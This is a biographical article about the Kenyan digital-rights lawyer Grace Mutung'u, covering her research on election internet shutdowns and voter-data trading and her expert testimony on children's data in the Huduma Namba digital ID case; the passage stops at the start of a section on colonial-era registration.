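# Grace Mutung'u: Kenyan lawyer and digital-rights researcher

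## Legal training, posts and current role

Grace Mutung'u is a Kenyan lawyer who researches law and public policy on information and communications technology, including the internet, mobile phones and government databases. She is an advocate of the High Court of Kenya, which means she can represent clients in the country's courts. She is best known for her work on Huduma Namba, the Kenyan government's digital identity scheme. She helped the people who challenged it in court and gave evidence for them. She has also studied the use of technology in elections and written about how digital identity systems affect people who never had identity papers. Some of her writing appears under the names Grace Bomu and Grace Mutungu.

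### Education

In OpenGlobalRights' *An interview with practitioners on the front lines of datafication*, Mutung'u recalled studying information systems management at Strathmore College during the gap that Kenyan students usually have between high school and university. This was just after the Y2K scare, around 2000. She then studied law at the University of Nairobi, where judgments by English lords of the 1800s seemed remote to her. It helped her to notice that a judge's test for deciding a case is much like a conditional statement in a program: if these facts hold, then this result follows. Kenya was also debating whether to reform its constitution, and student movements at the university took part. She traces her interest in human rights to that debate, particularly the question of what freedom of expression would mean once people had mobile phones.

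Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation that has published Mutung'u's work, lists in her profile a bachelor of laws from Nairobi and a master's in contemporary diplomacy from the University of Malta. The diplomacy degree is relevant to a technology lawyer because the university offers it with Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats and also teaches internet governance, the rules and institutions that governments, companies and engineers use to decide how the internet runs (Diplo, *Annual Report 2024*). The degree had a specialisation in internet governance by June 2013, when Nikolic (2013), in *Apply now or share*, wrote to Mutung'u from Diplo about the next intake and asked her to pass on the announcement. It is unclear whether she was then a prospective student, a former student or just a useful contact.

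Her published profiles do not list the years she earned her two degrees or was admitted as an advocate, or any firm or chambers where she has practised.

Mutung'u describes her career mainly in terms of policy work. She told OpenGlobalRights that in the early 2000s, people in the field were still trying to persuade governments to use email, while Kenya was breaking up its big state telephone company and looking for ways to bring more firms into the market. Later, the same people were asking for checks on governments that had eagerly taken up technology. According to biographies from around 2020, she had worked in ICT policy for a little over ten years, which would put her start nearer 2010. She may have done the earlier work as a student.

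### Posts

Her longest-running affiliation is with the Kenya ICT Action Network, or KICTANet, where she has been an associate doing policy and legal analysis. A project linked to the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference, created the network in 2003. KICTANet's *Kenya UPR joint stakeholder report 2024* (2024) describes four lines of work (policy advocacy, stakeholder engagement, training and research) and a membership that includes government, industry, engineers, academics, the media and development agencies. KICTANet convenes meetings, publishes briefs and hosts a busy public mailing list, but it has no regulatory power. Some of the few firm dates in Mutung'u's career come from the mailing list.

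In October 2015, Githaiga (2015), in *2015 Internet Governance Forum Ambassadors*, joined in congratulating Mutung'u and another member, Mwendwa Kivuva, on becoming Internet Society ambassadors to that year's Internet Governance Forum, the annual UN meeting on internet policy. In 2018 Mutung'u and the lawyer Mercy Mutemi researched and wrote the network's brief on data protection. A year later a list member asked who was paying for the Kenya School of Internet Governance, a KICTANet training programme, and whether sponsors might use it to indoctrinate people. Bomu (2019), in *Call to participate at the 4th edition of Kenya School of Internet*, answered that funders supplied the resources and KICTANet convened the school. She attributed the lack of formal accreditation to the disruptive history of internet policy making.

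She has also been a curator for the Geneva Internet Platform, covering internet governance in Sub-Saharan Africa. The platform, which the Swiss authorities set up and Diplo runs, follows digital policy across international bodies and publishes updates and briefings for diplomats and others who cannot attend every meeting. Each curator selects and summarises the important developments in one region or subject. Research ICT Africa mentions her post but gives no dates.

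The same profile lists a 2016/17 senior fellowship on information controls at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Information controls are measures a state or party uses to limit, watch or shape what people say and read. According to Women in Identity's November 2019 interview, *Grace Mutung'u*, she began the fellowship in 2016 to look at internet shutdowns during the Ugandan and Kenyan elections.

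After that she was a research fellow at the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University, where she had studied computing. CIPIT is a think tank and training centre that opened in 2012 under Isaac Rutenberg and works on intellectual property and technology law and policy. In 2019 Mutung'u signed the centre's published comment on Kenya's data protection bill as a research fellow. She still held the post in December 2020, when *Digital ID and Risk of Statelessness* (Mutung'u and Rutenberg, 2020) described CIPIT as doing policy research on digital identity across Africa. The centre has continued to work on the subject, including in *A Report on the Study of Government Digital Services and Digital ID* (2025), which covers Kenya and Zambia.

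### Doctoral study and present role

Her affiliation had changed by March 2022. In *The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, an article on women and digital identity, Mutung'u (2022) listed her institution as the University of Nairobi School of Law and did not mention CIPIT. She did not state her role there, which could have been, for example, lecturer, visiting researcher or doctoral student. No dated source confirms that she has begun or completed a doctorate.

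Several undated and probably old profiles still call her a CIPIT fellow, including Research ICT Africa's and ORF's *Grace Mutungu*. (ORF is an Indian think tank that published an article of hers in January 2021.) CIPIT's own team page, which names Melissa Omino as director and Rutenberg as founder, does not list her. That page must be later than December 2020, when Rutenberg was still director. Internet Society's *Grace Bomu*, another undated profile, calls her a KICTANet associate and mentions no other post, so her tie to KICTANet is the most likely to have lasted. She was still active in 2024. That August, Center for Financial Inclusion's *Citizen Experiences with DPI in Kenya* (2024), a paper on the country's newer digital ID, the Maisha Namba, thanked her for comments on drafts but did not name her employer. Her current post is unconfirmed.

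### Privacy and data protection in Kenyan law

Most of her work relies on Article 31 of Kenya's 2010 Constitution, the right to privacy. The article protects people against searches of their person, home or property, seizure of their possessions, and violations of the privacy of their communications. Its most important clause for government databases bars anyone from "unnecessarily" requiring or revealing information about a person's family or private affairs. The word "unnecessarily" is very important because a state that seeks to collect everyone's fingerprints will argue that the collection is necessary.

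Under Article 24, a measure that restricts a constitutional right must be rational, necessary and proportionate. KICTANet's *Data Protection in Kenya* (2018), the brief by Mutung'u and Mutemi, cites an April 2018 case in which the High Court considered a system to weed out counterfeit phones. The system would have had access to the identity numbers of handsets and SIM cards and to subscribers' call records. The court found that it would limit privacy and held that any such limit must strictly satisfy Article 24. Other judgments had required petitioners to show how the action they complained of affected them, which is harder for someone who fears how an official might use a database in the future than for someone whose photograph appears in an advertisement.

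When the brief came out, Kenya had no general data protection law, only rules for particular kinds of data. Banking law kept financial information confidential, statutes on children and on HIV protected identities, and election regulations covered voters' biometrics, such as fingerprints. These rules left wide gaps. Schools collected pupils' details without having to protect them from unauthorised use, and telecoms licence conditions did not apply to Facebook or Twitter. Officials had drafted bills in 2009 and 2012, both limited to automated processing, but neither reached Parliament. At the same time, the government was moving records of births, deaths, marriages, tax, driving licences and schooling into central databases. Mutung'u and Mutemi called for a law, enforced by an independent authority, that would require informed consent and notice of breaches, let people see and correct their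 records, and protect them from fully automated decisions.

Kenya enacted its Data Protection Act in November 2019. In its statement *Kenya*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 welcomed the Act as the country's first coherent set of rules on collecting, storing, processing, sharing and transferring personal data, with legal recourse for people whose data is misused. The Act gives effect to Article 31 of the constitution. It places duties on "data controllers", who decide how and why to process personal data, and on "data processors", who process it for them. In the KICTANet brief's example, a shopping mall that hires a security company to film its entrances is the controller and the company is the processor. Section 31 of the Act, which Mutung'u cites in her 2022 article, requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A Data Protection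 Commissioner oversees all this.

While the Act was still a bill, Mutung'u set out what she and CIPIT wanted from it in *The 2019 Data Protection Bill*. She supported the new commissioner but asked for more predictable decisions and less discretion. She proposed tiered registration because some of the digital businesses CIPIT had dealt with were one-person operations that could not handle the same paperwork as a company with a compliance department. She wanted every breach disclosed publicly, even if the lost data was encrypted or anonymised, arguing that tools for undoing both were increasingly available. Her most ambitious request was that the commissioner review and approve every government programme that collected personal data. She also wanted the new law to amend the Registration of Persons Act, because the government was running Huduma Namba under it.

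Kenya's Data Protection Act, 2019 did little at first. In Ubisecure's podcast *Let's Talk About Digital Identity with Grace Mutung'u*, recorded after the High Court's 2020 judgment on Huduma Namba, Mutung'u said the Act came in while the case was already under way, and that Kenya still had no data commissioner's office and no regulations to give the law its detail. Immaculate Kassait became the first commissioner. Gichana (2025), in *Revisiting the Data Protection Act, 2019*, treats the High Court's decision on Worldcoin, a company that offered financial rewards for biometric data captured by a device called the Orb, as a landmark test of the office's authority.

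### The identity card as proof of citizenship

A Kenyan's national identity card confirms their name and is the accepted proof of citizenship. Mutung'u told Ubisecure that Kenyans expect to show it to enter a building, and that people without one struggle to get jobs and financial services.

The Registration of Persons Act, which governs the card, dates from 1947, before independence. In *Kenya's transition to digital ID not without risks*, Mutung'u argues that its drafters saw government as a means of policing Kenyans rather than serving them. The Act requires citizens to register in person or face criminal penalties, but barely addresses whether there is an office within reach. Amendments have mostly strengthened the national registration bureau, which can decide who gets a card, revoke cards and arrest people for registration offences.

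Parliament created the legal basis for Huduma Namba by inserting three clauses into the same Act. To enrol, a person had to produce a birth certificate or a national identity card. People from border districts, where few parents register births, often had neither. Some members of minorities whose citizenship officials had long questioned also lacked both documents.

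## KICTANet and research on elections in Kenya and Uganda

Mutung'u's work on digital identity grew out of her research on elections. From 2016 to 2018, partly for KICTANet and partly on a fellowship, she studied what governments and parties in Kenya and Uganda did with phone networks, social media and voter records around polling day. She later told Women in Identity that governments had a growing incentive to keep the internet on because they were using it for their own political ends, and that this had shifted her attention from shutdowns to personal data.

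### The case against an election shutdown

In July 2017, ahead of Kenya's election on 8 August, KICTANet published *Building trust between the state and citizens*, a brief on internet shutdowns. Mutung'u led the research and writing. The Communications Authority, which regulates telecoms, had said there might be a shutdown if there was violence. In December 2016, internet access had failed in the parliament building for a whole morning while the National Assembly voted on a disputed election bill, and nobody had explained why.

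She and her colleagues concluded that Kenyan law gave no basis for a shutdown. The most likely basis was the Preservation of Public Security Act, which lets the president make any regulations public security requires. But the Act predates independence, and Article 24 of the 2010 Constitution sets a stricter standard. A law must specify which right it limits and leave the core of that right intact. They also relied on *Okuta v Attorney General*, in which the High Court had struck down the offence of criminal defamation, partly because other remedies would serve the same purpose. Kenya already had a statute against hate speech, the National Cohesion and Integration Act, and a commission to enforce it, so cutting off everyone's internet to stop some people's hate speech would be disproportionate. A government could instead declare a state of emergency, but then Parliament would have a say and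 the Supreme Court could rule on whether the measures were valid. Strictly, this argument shows that a shutdown order would probably fail in court, not that no law could support one.

The brief also includes practical objections to shutdowns. Kenya's undersea cables also serve its landlocked neighbours, and a partial block would require internet providers to inspect traffic and choose what to let through. Kenyans were moving more than 12 billion shillings a day by mobile money, and a seven-hour outage in June 2017 had cost Safaricom, the largest operator, an estimated 2.6 billion. Some of the other figures are less reliable. The brief gives a loss of $2.2 million for Uganda as the cost of its 2016 election shutdown in one place and as a figure for 2015 in another.

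KICTANet asked the government, the regulator and the phone companies to promise publicly that they would keep the internet open. It wanted any shutdown order to be public and to have legal backing, such as a court order. It also wanted election observers to report on whether the internet stayed open, and operators to have a way to dispute the regulator's directives without risking their licences. None of the mobile operators that carried out Africa's 2016 shutdowns had asked a court to interpret the order.

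According to Techweez (2017), the Communications Authority tweeted on 2 August that it would not shut down the internet during the election period but would shut down fake websites carrying fake news. This was close to the promise KICTANet had wanted. There is no evidence that the brief prompted the statement, and Mutung'u later gave other reasons for the government's restraint.

Apart from the 2018 data protection brief, her signed work for the network in these years was smaller. She edited *The Kenya Internet Governance Forum*, a report on the July 2017 forum drafted by Okal, Aganyo and Muchiri (2017). She also followed the data protection bill on the mailing list. In a July 2019 post preserved in KICTANet's *Data Protection Bill Progress* (2019), she told members that the bill appeared to have had its first reading, that she could not find an official copy online, and that they should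 get their comments ready.

### Uganda and Kenya compared

The Open Technology Fund, a US-funded body that supports work against internet censorship and surveillance, paid for her fellowship at the Berkman Klein Center. She told Si, in *Kenya, Past and Present*, that the research covered Kenya and Uganda because Uganda had voted in 2016, Kenya would vote in 2017, and the two were alike enough for Kenya to learn from its neighbour. Uganda had shut down the internet twice, for four days around the election and for a day at the president's inauguration. She did not think any African country, including Kenya and South Africa, was safe from shutdowns.

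In her account of the fellowship for the fund, Mutung'u described how the governments of Uganda and Kenya controlled information by different means. Uganda's government blocked social media and mobile payments, saying it wanted to stop rumours. She read this as a claim to be protecting weaker people from manipulation. Post-election reports had found no separation between the Ugandan government and the ruling party, and she concluded that the shutdown served the party. Kenya's government left social media open and tried to influence what people saw there. It had a communications unit full of young people, while the ruling Jubilee Party hired Cambridge Analytica, a British political data firm, and the opposition hired a data firm of its own. The government did, however, order four television stations off the air after the vote, when the opposition candidate held a mock swearing-in to contest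 the president's victory.

In an October 2017 talk at Harvard, Mutung'u discussed why Kenya had not followed Uganda in shutting down the internet. The Berkman Klein Center's *Did Fake News Save Kenya from an Internet Shutdown?* (2017) contains notes on the talk. The Supreme Court had just annulled the August presidential election over irregularities, and the repeat was days away. She said all the signs had pointed to a shutdown. She thought the government had held back because much of the false content helped it, because fake news was bringing more people to the polls, and because a shutdown might have done it too much political damage.

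Her explanation is plausible but hard to check, since it concerns why officials did not order a shutdown. Her comparison with Uganda also weakens the first reason, because Uganda's incumbent was courting young voters on social media too and his government still blocked it. If social media's usefulness did not prevent a shutdown in Uganda, the political damage from a shutdown probably mattered more in Kenya.

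She told the Harvard audience that most of the false stories spread through private WhatsApp groups, where outsiders could not see them and readers trusted the sender. Much of the material was professionally made. Facebook had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement on how to spot fake news, but she thought the technology companies had not understood why Kenyans treat elections as a matter of life and death. She also saw some good in the arguments over false stories, because they often led people to discuss old injustices that formal truth and reconciliation efforts had failed to settle.

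In January 2018 she sent a report on the same subject, *Moving forward while looking back*, to the KICTANet list. Moitui (2018) thanked her for sharing it in *Freedom Online in Kenya's 2017 Election*. KICTANet's summary of the report, *Freedom online in Kenya’s 2017 elections*, includes the point about false stories and history, but neither her post nor the summary names the report's author.

Mutung’u listed monitoring of mobile devices, compulsory SIM card registration and manipulation of content as controls in Kenya and Uganda. Governments usually justify these controls on grounds of national security and public order. They present SIM registration, which ties each phone number to a named person, as a solution to crimes involving phones, but she found no safeguards limiting how the state could use it for surveillance.

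She argued that these controls burden young people most. Many cannot find jobs and run small businesses that depend on mobile internet, so they bear the cost of complying with new rules. Most of those prosecuted under Kenya's election-period rules on political messages were also young, although pastors, elders and politicians are thought to have more power to mobilise voters. She gave no figures. Both countries have populations mostly under 35, so most defendants would probably be young even if the police were not singling young people out. The economic argument is stronger because it does not depend on the defendants' ages.

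### From the voter register to the text message

Kenyan law requires the electoral commission to publish the voter register so that anyone can check it for people who are dead or too young to vote. Mutung'u told Women in Identity that the first published version revealed too much, including identity numbers, and that policy advocates immediately called the commission about it. Around the same time, people harvested some of the data or bought it from election officials. Traders then repackaged it and sold bulk messaging services to politicians, who could target voters registered in one area or those whose names suggested they shared the candidate's ethnicity.

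The messages did not need to be extreme. Many were poems, or Bible verses about leadership, adjusted to stir ethnic loyalty.

She described this trade further in a study for Tactical Tech, a non-profit that researches the social effects of technology. It was one of 14 country studies of how political campaigns use personal data. Later researchers date the full report to June 2018, and Tactical Tech published its summary, *Kenya: Data and Digital Election Campaigning* (2018), on 31 July 2018, although its resource page lists the study as first published in May 2023.

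The research used a practitioner's methods more than a survey researcher's. The summary's evidence includes campaign texts, online advertisements, party recruitment tools and a government tender. Its account of the market in contact lists relies on what political operatives said. It includes no estimate of how many voters received targeted messages.

According to Tactical Tech's report of her findings, the commission had collected each voter's identity number, biometrics, polling station and phone number in a mass registration drive in early 2017. Candidates could buy the register, and the public could query it online or by text message, which left full names and identity numbers open to automated copying. Parties also had their own membership lists, which they must submit to show their ethnic and regional diversity. Some citizens found themselves on these lists without having agreed to join.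 One possible reason is that parties reportedly used mobile money agents' transaction records to sign people up without their knowledge in both 2013 and 2017, as Mutung'u and Mutemi wrote in the 2018 data protection brief for KICTANet.

Mutung'u found that between those two elections, campaigns had moved from targeting broad demographic groups to more personal approaches. Supporters added people to WhatsApp and Telegram groups, often without asking, and parties bought targeted advertisements on search engines and social media. Late in the campaign, the National Cohesion and Integration Commission identified 21 political WhatsApp groups that it said were spreading hate speech. Nobody outside the commission knew how it had read encrypted messages, though people guessed that officials had joined the groups or that members had leaked the messages.

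The best independent support for her account is a CIPIT survey by other researchers, which Mude (2021) discusses in *Political Micro-Targeting in Kenya*, a legal analysis in a Strathmore journal. In the survey, 22% of respondents had received messages that used their first name, but only 4% said they had given parties their contact details, so the parties must have got many of the details elsewhere. The survey does not show that officials sold them. The evidence for that is Mutung'u's own statement and her 2019 comment on the data protection bill, where she wrote that CIPIT's research had found government agencies sharing and selling voter registration details and phone numbers.

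Mutung'u thought it very hard to say that the parties had broken any rules. The law required the register to be published. The messages did not amount to hate speech, and Kenya had no general law against using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

In Mude's reading, by contrast, some of the conduct was illegal and went unpunished. Guidelines issued by the communications regulator in July 2017 already required a person's consent to political messages. Anyone sending them in bulk had to use a licensed provider and submit the exact text in advance. Phone companies also already owed their customers confidentiality. Mutung'u's argument is stronger on the wording of the messages and the reuse of the published register.

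The 2019 Data Protection Act has not fully closed that gap. It generally requires consent before a party collects and profiles voters' data, but it exempts public records, including the voter register. Mude points out that in 2019 a court ordered the electoral commission to publish voters' full identity numbers for a by-election, reasoning that they were not confidential. Party membership lists are also open to inspection, so a rival party can copy members' details from the public file, although their own party needs their consent to use those details for campaigning.

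### How much did Cambridge Analytica matter?

At Harvard, Mutung'u said the firm might have been responsible for much of the professionally produced false content, through its work for the incumbent's party. Two years later, she told Women in Identity that companies like it had taught Kenyan politicians to campaign constantly, through memes and messages that reached the regular news even when the next election was three years away.

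The evidence for the first claim is weak. The firm told the BBC in 2017 that it was not building individual profiles of Kenyan voters and that harvesting data on the scale of recent American campaigns was impossible there, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Journalists later suggested that it had profiled Kenyans by their fears and needs, but Mude advises scepticism about this too, because the firm was accused of exaggerating its abilities in order to sell its services.

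Mude also objects to the word "micro-targeting", which properly means tailoring messages to the concerns or personality of narrow groups of voters. In the 2018 brief, Mutung'u and Mutemi had called it highly probable that someone had used government data to micro-target Kenyans. Mude found no sign of such precise tailoring, apart from whatever Cambridge Analytica did. A name and a polling station were often enough to guess a person's politics, and the texts were otherwise the same for everyone in the electoral district. This fits Mutung'u's own description of the trade in voter data, which did not depend on foreign psychologists.

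Others also made propaganda, including Harris Media, a Texas company that created *The Real Raila*, an online campaign attacking the opposition leader Raila Odinga. Privacy International traced the campaign to the company through an internet address their websites shared. Mutung'u's study for Tactical Tech lists Harris Media, Cambridge Analytica, Kenyan consultants and social media influencers, and finds that all sides used such help. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* reported that coordinated pro-government bloggers had manipulated conversations on Twitter and Facebook. Her study is therefore a better guide to who made the content than her remark at Harvard a few months earlier.

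None of this shows whether the firm changed any votes, and Mutung'u did not say that it had decided the election. The Nation went further, treating the more than 100 deaths in election-related violence as a measure of such campaigning's effect. But Privacy International, citing Human Rights Watch, put the deaths in Nairobi after the August vote at 33 or more and attributed most of them to police action. Those deaths are therefore poor evidence of the effect of targeted advertisements.

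Her second claim has somewhat more support. Allan Cheboi, an investigator at Code for Africa, said in Global Voices' *How to use social media to win an election* (2023) that once Cambridge Analytica's alleged smear campaigns became public, Kenyans saw them as easy to copy. He was describing the 2022 election, in which the firm had no part because it had closed in 2018.

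## Expert witness in the Huduma Namba case

The voter lists Mutung'u had studied were valuable to campaigns because they put names, identity numbers and phone numbers in one place. Huduma Namba was to do the same for everyone living in Kenya and link the result to other government databases. In 2019 three organisations challenged the scheme in court. Mutung'u told Ubisecure that she did research for the petitioners, and she testified as an expert witness on how the scheme would affect children.

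### One register, one number

Parliament created the scheme, officially the National Integrated Identity Management System (NIIMS), through an amendment that took effect on 18 January 2019. The amendment's text appears in the High Court of Kenya's judgment on the three petitions, *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020). The amendment provided for a national population register as the single source of personal information on citizens and registered foreigners. Everyone in the register would get a unique number. The system would also take in registration data from other agencies, check identities, and support the printing of passports, driving licences, birth certificates and other documents.

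A hospital treating someone on national health insurance would send a request to the central database to confirm the patient's identity. A clerk can compare a person's fingerprints with the one record that the person claims as their own, or search the whole database to see whether that person has already enrolled under another name. Only the search needs a database of everyone's prints, because the stored copy used for the simple comparison can be kept on a card that the person carries.

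Karanja Kibicho, the interior ministry official who ran the system, told the court that the government had wanted a single register since 1989. About ten institutions still kept largely separate databases. An earlier system had combined their records, including the errors, so the government decided to collect the information again in person. By his count, more than 31 million people enrolled, about 65% of the population. The form also asked about farming and employment because other ministries wanted that information.

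The law covered more data than the form. Its definition of biometrics included earlobe shape, voice and DNA as well as fingerprints, and the law also provided for recording GPS coordinates. Kibicho said officials had taken only fingerprints and photographs. He said the law mentioned DNA to provide for as many unique identifiers as possible.

### The petitioners and their witnesses

The first petitioner, the Nubian Rights Forum, represents a minority whose members have long had to go through extra vetting to get identity cards. People needed existing papers to enrol in Huduma Namba, so the forum argued that the scheme would extend this discrimination to health care, schooling and farm subsidies. The second petitioner, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, is a non-governmental organisation and called Mutung'u as an expert witness. The third, the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, is a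 public body set up under the constitution. It wanted a proper legal framework first but did not oppose the scheme in principle. The Law Society of Kenya supported the petitions, while the Child Welfare Society of Kenya sided with the government.

Other witnesses dealt with the technology. Anand Venkatanarayanan, who had given evidence against India's Aadhaar identity system, explained that no two scans of the same finger are identical, so engineers must decide how close a match has to be. Requiring a near-perfect match lets people whose prints have changed with age enrol twice, while accepting a loose one means the system will turn away some new applicants as duplicates. He said biometrics were stable after the age of 15 but "wildly variable before that". Alice Munyua covered security and exclusion, and argued that making it a crime to break into a database does not make the database secure.

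### Her evidence on children

Mutung'u swore her affidavit on 12 April 2019. She began with two treaties Kenya had signed that give children a right to privacy, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and its African counterpart. She also drew on the European Union's data protection regulation for the idea that children need extra protection because they may know less about their rights and the risks of sharing data.

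She mainly argued that children change, and that a record made in childhood should not limit an adult's opportunities. She said a school database, for example, could reasonably hold a child's name, parentage and schools, but should leave out opinions about why the child did well or badly. If officials had to record such opinions, they should keep them out of any automated decision.

She did not think consent was enough protection, because people who need a service will click through any consent request to get it, and children may not understand what they are agreeing to. She thought the law therefore had to limit what officials could do, by making them state their purpose and collect only the data it required. Parents should be able to see and correct their children's data, and children should be able to take it elsewhere or have it destroyed once they grew up. She also wanted limits on sending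 the data abroad. In court she said the petitioners wanted an assurance that nobody would export children's data to train artificial intelligence systems.

She feared that a large data system would have the opposite effect. Because children's bodies keep changing, officials would have to keep updating their records, which she said would amount to constant surveillance. The government replied that school and health records would stay in their own databases and that NIIMS would hold only registration and identity data. This was a fair answer to her school example, but it was less reassuring because officials had already used the enrolment form to ask adults about their farms and jobs.

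Mutung'u also argued that the government had no legal basis for registering children. Section 2 of the Registration of Persons Act, the law Parliament had amended, applied only to citizens aged 18 or over. She later told Ubisecure that children do not usually go to government offices alone, so it is unclear why anyone needs to authenticate a six-year-old.

### Cross-examination

A lawyer for the interior ministry, Mr Regeru, questioned her expertise. She confirmed that she had given the court no documents showing that she was an expert on children's digital rights. She also conceded that she was not familiar with how NIIMS worked and so did not know how it affected those rights. She had read a government affidavit that mentioned encryption and special technical safeguards for children's data.

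The government was partly responsible for her not knowing the design. She said the Kenya Human Rights Commission had asked the interior ministry for technical information in December 2018 and received no reply. As credentials, she cited her studies, her Harvard fellowship, which had been extended into 2017–18, and her comments on Kenya's access to information and data protection bills. This was good evidence of expertise in technology law, but none of it specifically concerned children.

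The concession damaged what she said about how the system operated, but did much less harm to her claim that the law contained no safeguards for children, since anyone could check that by reading the law.

Some of her answers went too far. She called digitising children's data a "harmful cultural practice", a phrase from the constitution's list of things the state must protect children from, and said NIIMS as designed had no benefit. Questioned by another lawyer, Dr Nyaundi, she accepted that the government could collect children's data with safeguards. She also agreed that it needed to know where children were born and who their parents were, but said it did not need this in digital form. She conceded to a third lawyer, Mr Bitta, that technical details belong in regulations and not in an Act. This helped the government less than it could have, because Kibicho confirmed that there were no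 regulations to guide the registration.

### Would registration prevent trafficking?

The government's strongest reason for including children was that registration would protect them. A Kenyan birth certificate has a serial number but no photograph or fingerprint, so it is hard to prove which child it belongs to. The government said traffickers exploited this. Janet Mucheru, the director of civil registration, added that people had used false documents to arrange illegal adoptions. She said biometric records would also make it quicker to reunite lost children with their families, because doing so without them required newspaper notices or DNA tests.

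Mutung'u did not believe that registration would stop trafficking. In India, she said, people other than the parents had registered children. A fingerprint can match a child to an earlier enrolment, but it can't show that the adult who enrolled the child was a parent. Still, if parents enrol a child who later goes missing, the record could help to identify that child.

The benefit would be smallest for young children. Kibicho testified that the exercise did not require fingerprints from children under six, and Venkatanarayanan's evidence suggested that older children's prints might not match reliably. Mucheru proposed a DNA database, which she said would make it easier to identify a child's parents. This argument was awkward for the government, which was also telling the court that it did not intend to collect DNA.

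### The ruling of January 2020

In their ruling of 30 January 2020, three judges said cross-examination had shown Mutung'u's expertise on children's data to be "rather limited", but that "one cannot fault the principles she presented to court".

The judges rejected Mutung'u's argument that the scheme could not cover children. The new section 9A of the Act contradicted the old section 2, so they applied the rule that a later provision overrides an earlier one. They also found the government's reasons for registering children reasonable.

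The judges agreed with her on safeguards. They wrote that children may be less aware of the risks and of their rights, in wording very close to the European text she had cited. The government had objected that European rules did not bind Kenya, and the judges preferred the privacy principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as their general standard. They wanted the law to set an age at which a child can consent, require a parent's consent below that age, and settle what happens to the data when the child becomes an adult.

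The Data Protection Act, which Parliament had passed after the hearing, required parental consent but did not define a child or deal with data collected in childhood once the person turned 18. The judges therefore found the legal protection of children's biometric data inadequate. The commission's lawyers had also argued for separate rules on children's data, so the finding did not rest on Mutung'u's evidence alone, but the judges explicitly connected that argument with her evidence.

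The petitioners lost most of the other arguments, as the High Court of Kenya set them out:

| Issue | Petitioners | Government | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public participation | The public had too little time and information | People could comment from the bill's publication in April 2018 | There was enough time |
| Omnibus bill | A bill amending many laws at once hid a major change | The changes were minor | The method was constitutional |
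| Senate | Counties had an interest, so the Senate should have voted | Population registration is a national function | The bill did not need the Senate |
| Fingerprints and other biometrics | Collection was excessive and lacked a clear purpose | The data would confirm people's identities | Biometrics were necessary for the scheme |
| DNA and GPS | Both were intrusive | Officials had collected neither | Both provisions were void |
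| Discrimination | Nubians would face the same barriers as before | Vetting applied to all border communities | The evidence did not show a violation |
| Exclusion | People without papers or clear fingerprints would lose services | Enrolment would stay open | The risk was real and required regulations, but did not invalidate the scheme |
| Data protection | The law did not protect the data | Existing laws were sufficient | The new Act still needed regulations and a commissioner |

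The judges let the government proceed with Huduma Namba and use the data it had collected, but only after it enacted a comprehensive regulatory framework that complied with the constitution. They declared the collection of DNA and GPS data unconstitutional only to the extent that no specific law authorised it, so Parliament could still allow it through a more careful law.

Mutung'u and Jaaziyah Satar summarised the judgment for CIPIT in *HUDUMA NAMBA JUDGEMENT SUMMARY* (2020), which contradicts itself on GPS. In one passage they report that the judges found collecting GPS coordinates necessary and therefore constitutional. Later they report the opposite and reproduce the order striking out the provision. The order prevails, and Mutung'u described it correctly to Ubisecure. The mistake may come from the judges' separate finding that biometric data was necessary for the scheme.

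### From Huduma cards to Maisha Namba

On 18 November 2020 the interior minister, Fred Matiang'i, announced the rollout of Huduma cards. The Katiba Institute, which litigates over the constitution, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai challenged the decision in a case to which Mutung'u was not a party. They argued that the government had not carried out the impact assessment required by section 31 of the Data Protection Act, and the High Court of Kenya agreed in *Republic v Mucheru* (2021).

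Officials had collected the data in early 2019, before the Act existed. Justice Ngaah held on 14 October 2021 that the Act applied anyway. He reasoned that the state's duty to protect privacy came from the constitution, so the Act had not imposed a new burden on it. By collecting the data first and legislating later, the state had "put the cart before the horse". He relied partly on the 2020 judgment, in which the judges had already found that the Act covered NIIMS data. He quashed the rollout and ordered the government to complete an assessment before processing the data or issuing cards.

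Ngaah also noted that another High Court bench had since struck down the 2018 amending Act because the National Assembly had passed it without the Senate. The judges in Mutung'u's case had decided the opposite. The government had appealed, and Ngaah was not certain of the appeal's status.

The government later replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba. According to Nairobi Law Monthly's *What is Maisha Namba?*, each person is meant to keep one number for life. It appears on the birth certificate, is used for school enrolment and health insurance, becomes the identity card number at 18, and goes on the death certificate. The scheme also includes a chip card, a digital ID and a master population register, so it closely resembles Huduma Namba.

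The High Court halted Maisha Namba in December 2023, again because there was no impact assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The court later lifted that order but imposed another on 25 July 2024, in a case brought by the rights group Haki na Sheria. Biometric Update reported in *Kenya's digital ID delivery back on* that Justice Lawrence Mugambi lifted the second order less than three weeks later because a long stoppage in issuing identity cards would harm the public. It is unclear whether the court has since decided the underlying constitutional challenge.

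By 2026 the rollout was moving quickly. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records* that the government produced more than 1.5 million identity cards between January and May. More than half a million cards were uncollected in June, according to The Star's *The Puzzle of 520,000 uncollected IDs as state struggles with sensitisation* (2026).

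Kenya's digital ID scheme now reaches children, the group Mutung'u testified about. As the government prepared to launch Maisha Namba, an official named Bitok said it would use its existing database and would not ask Kenyans for their biometrics again (Biometric Update's *Kenya approves Maisha Namba, plans launch this month*). In 2026, however, the Social Health Authority, which runs public health insurance, began taking biometrics from children aged seven to 17, with better health care as the incentive (Biometric Update's *Kenya expands digital ID program to minors through health sector rollout*).

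Hospitals notify the civil registration office of births electronically so that it can register each newborn and issue a number to be linked later to Maisha Namba. The digital birth registration platform enrolled 270,000 babies in two months, Macdonald reported in September (*Kenya’s digital birth registration platform enrols 270k newborns in two months*, 2026). In October the government was planning to extend it to hospitals under the Social Health Authority by December (Macdonald, *Kenya targets December rollout of digital birth registration across SHA hospitals*, 2026).

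## Research on digital identity and remarks on AI

In January 2020 the High Court let Huduma Namba go ahead and left the problem of people without identity documents to future regulations. In much of her later research, Mutung'u explains why regulations were unlikely to solve it. Between 2020 and 2022 she published a legal commentary with Isaac Rutenberg, a country study for Research ICT Africa and a journal article about women. In all three she traces the problem to the way the colonial government registered people.

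### The kipande and people without papers

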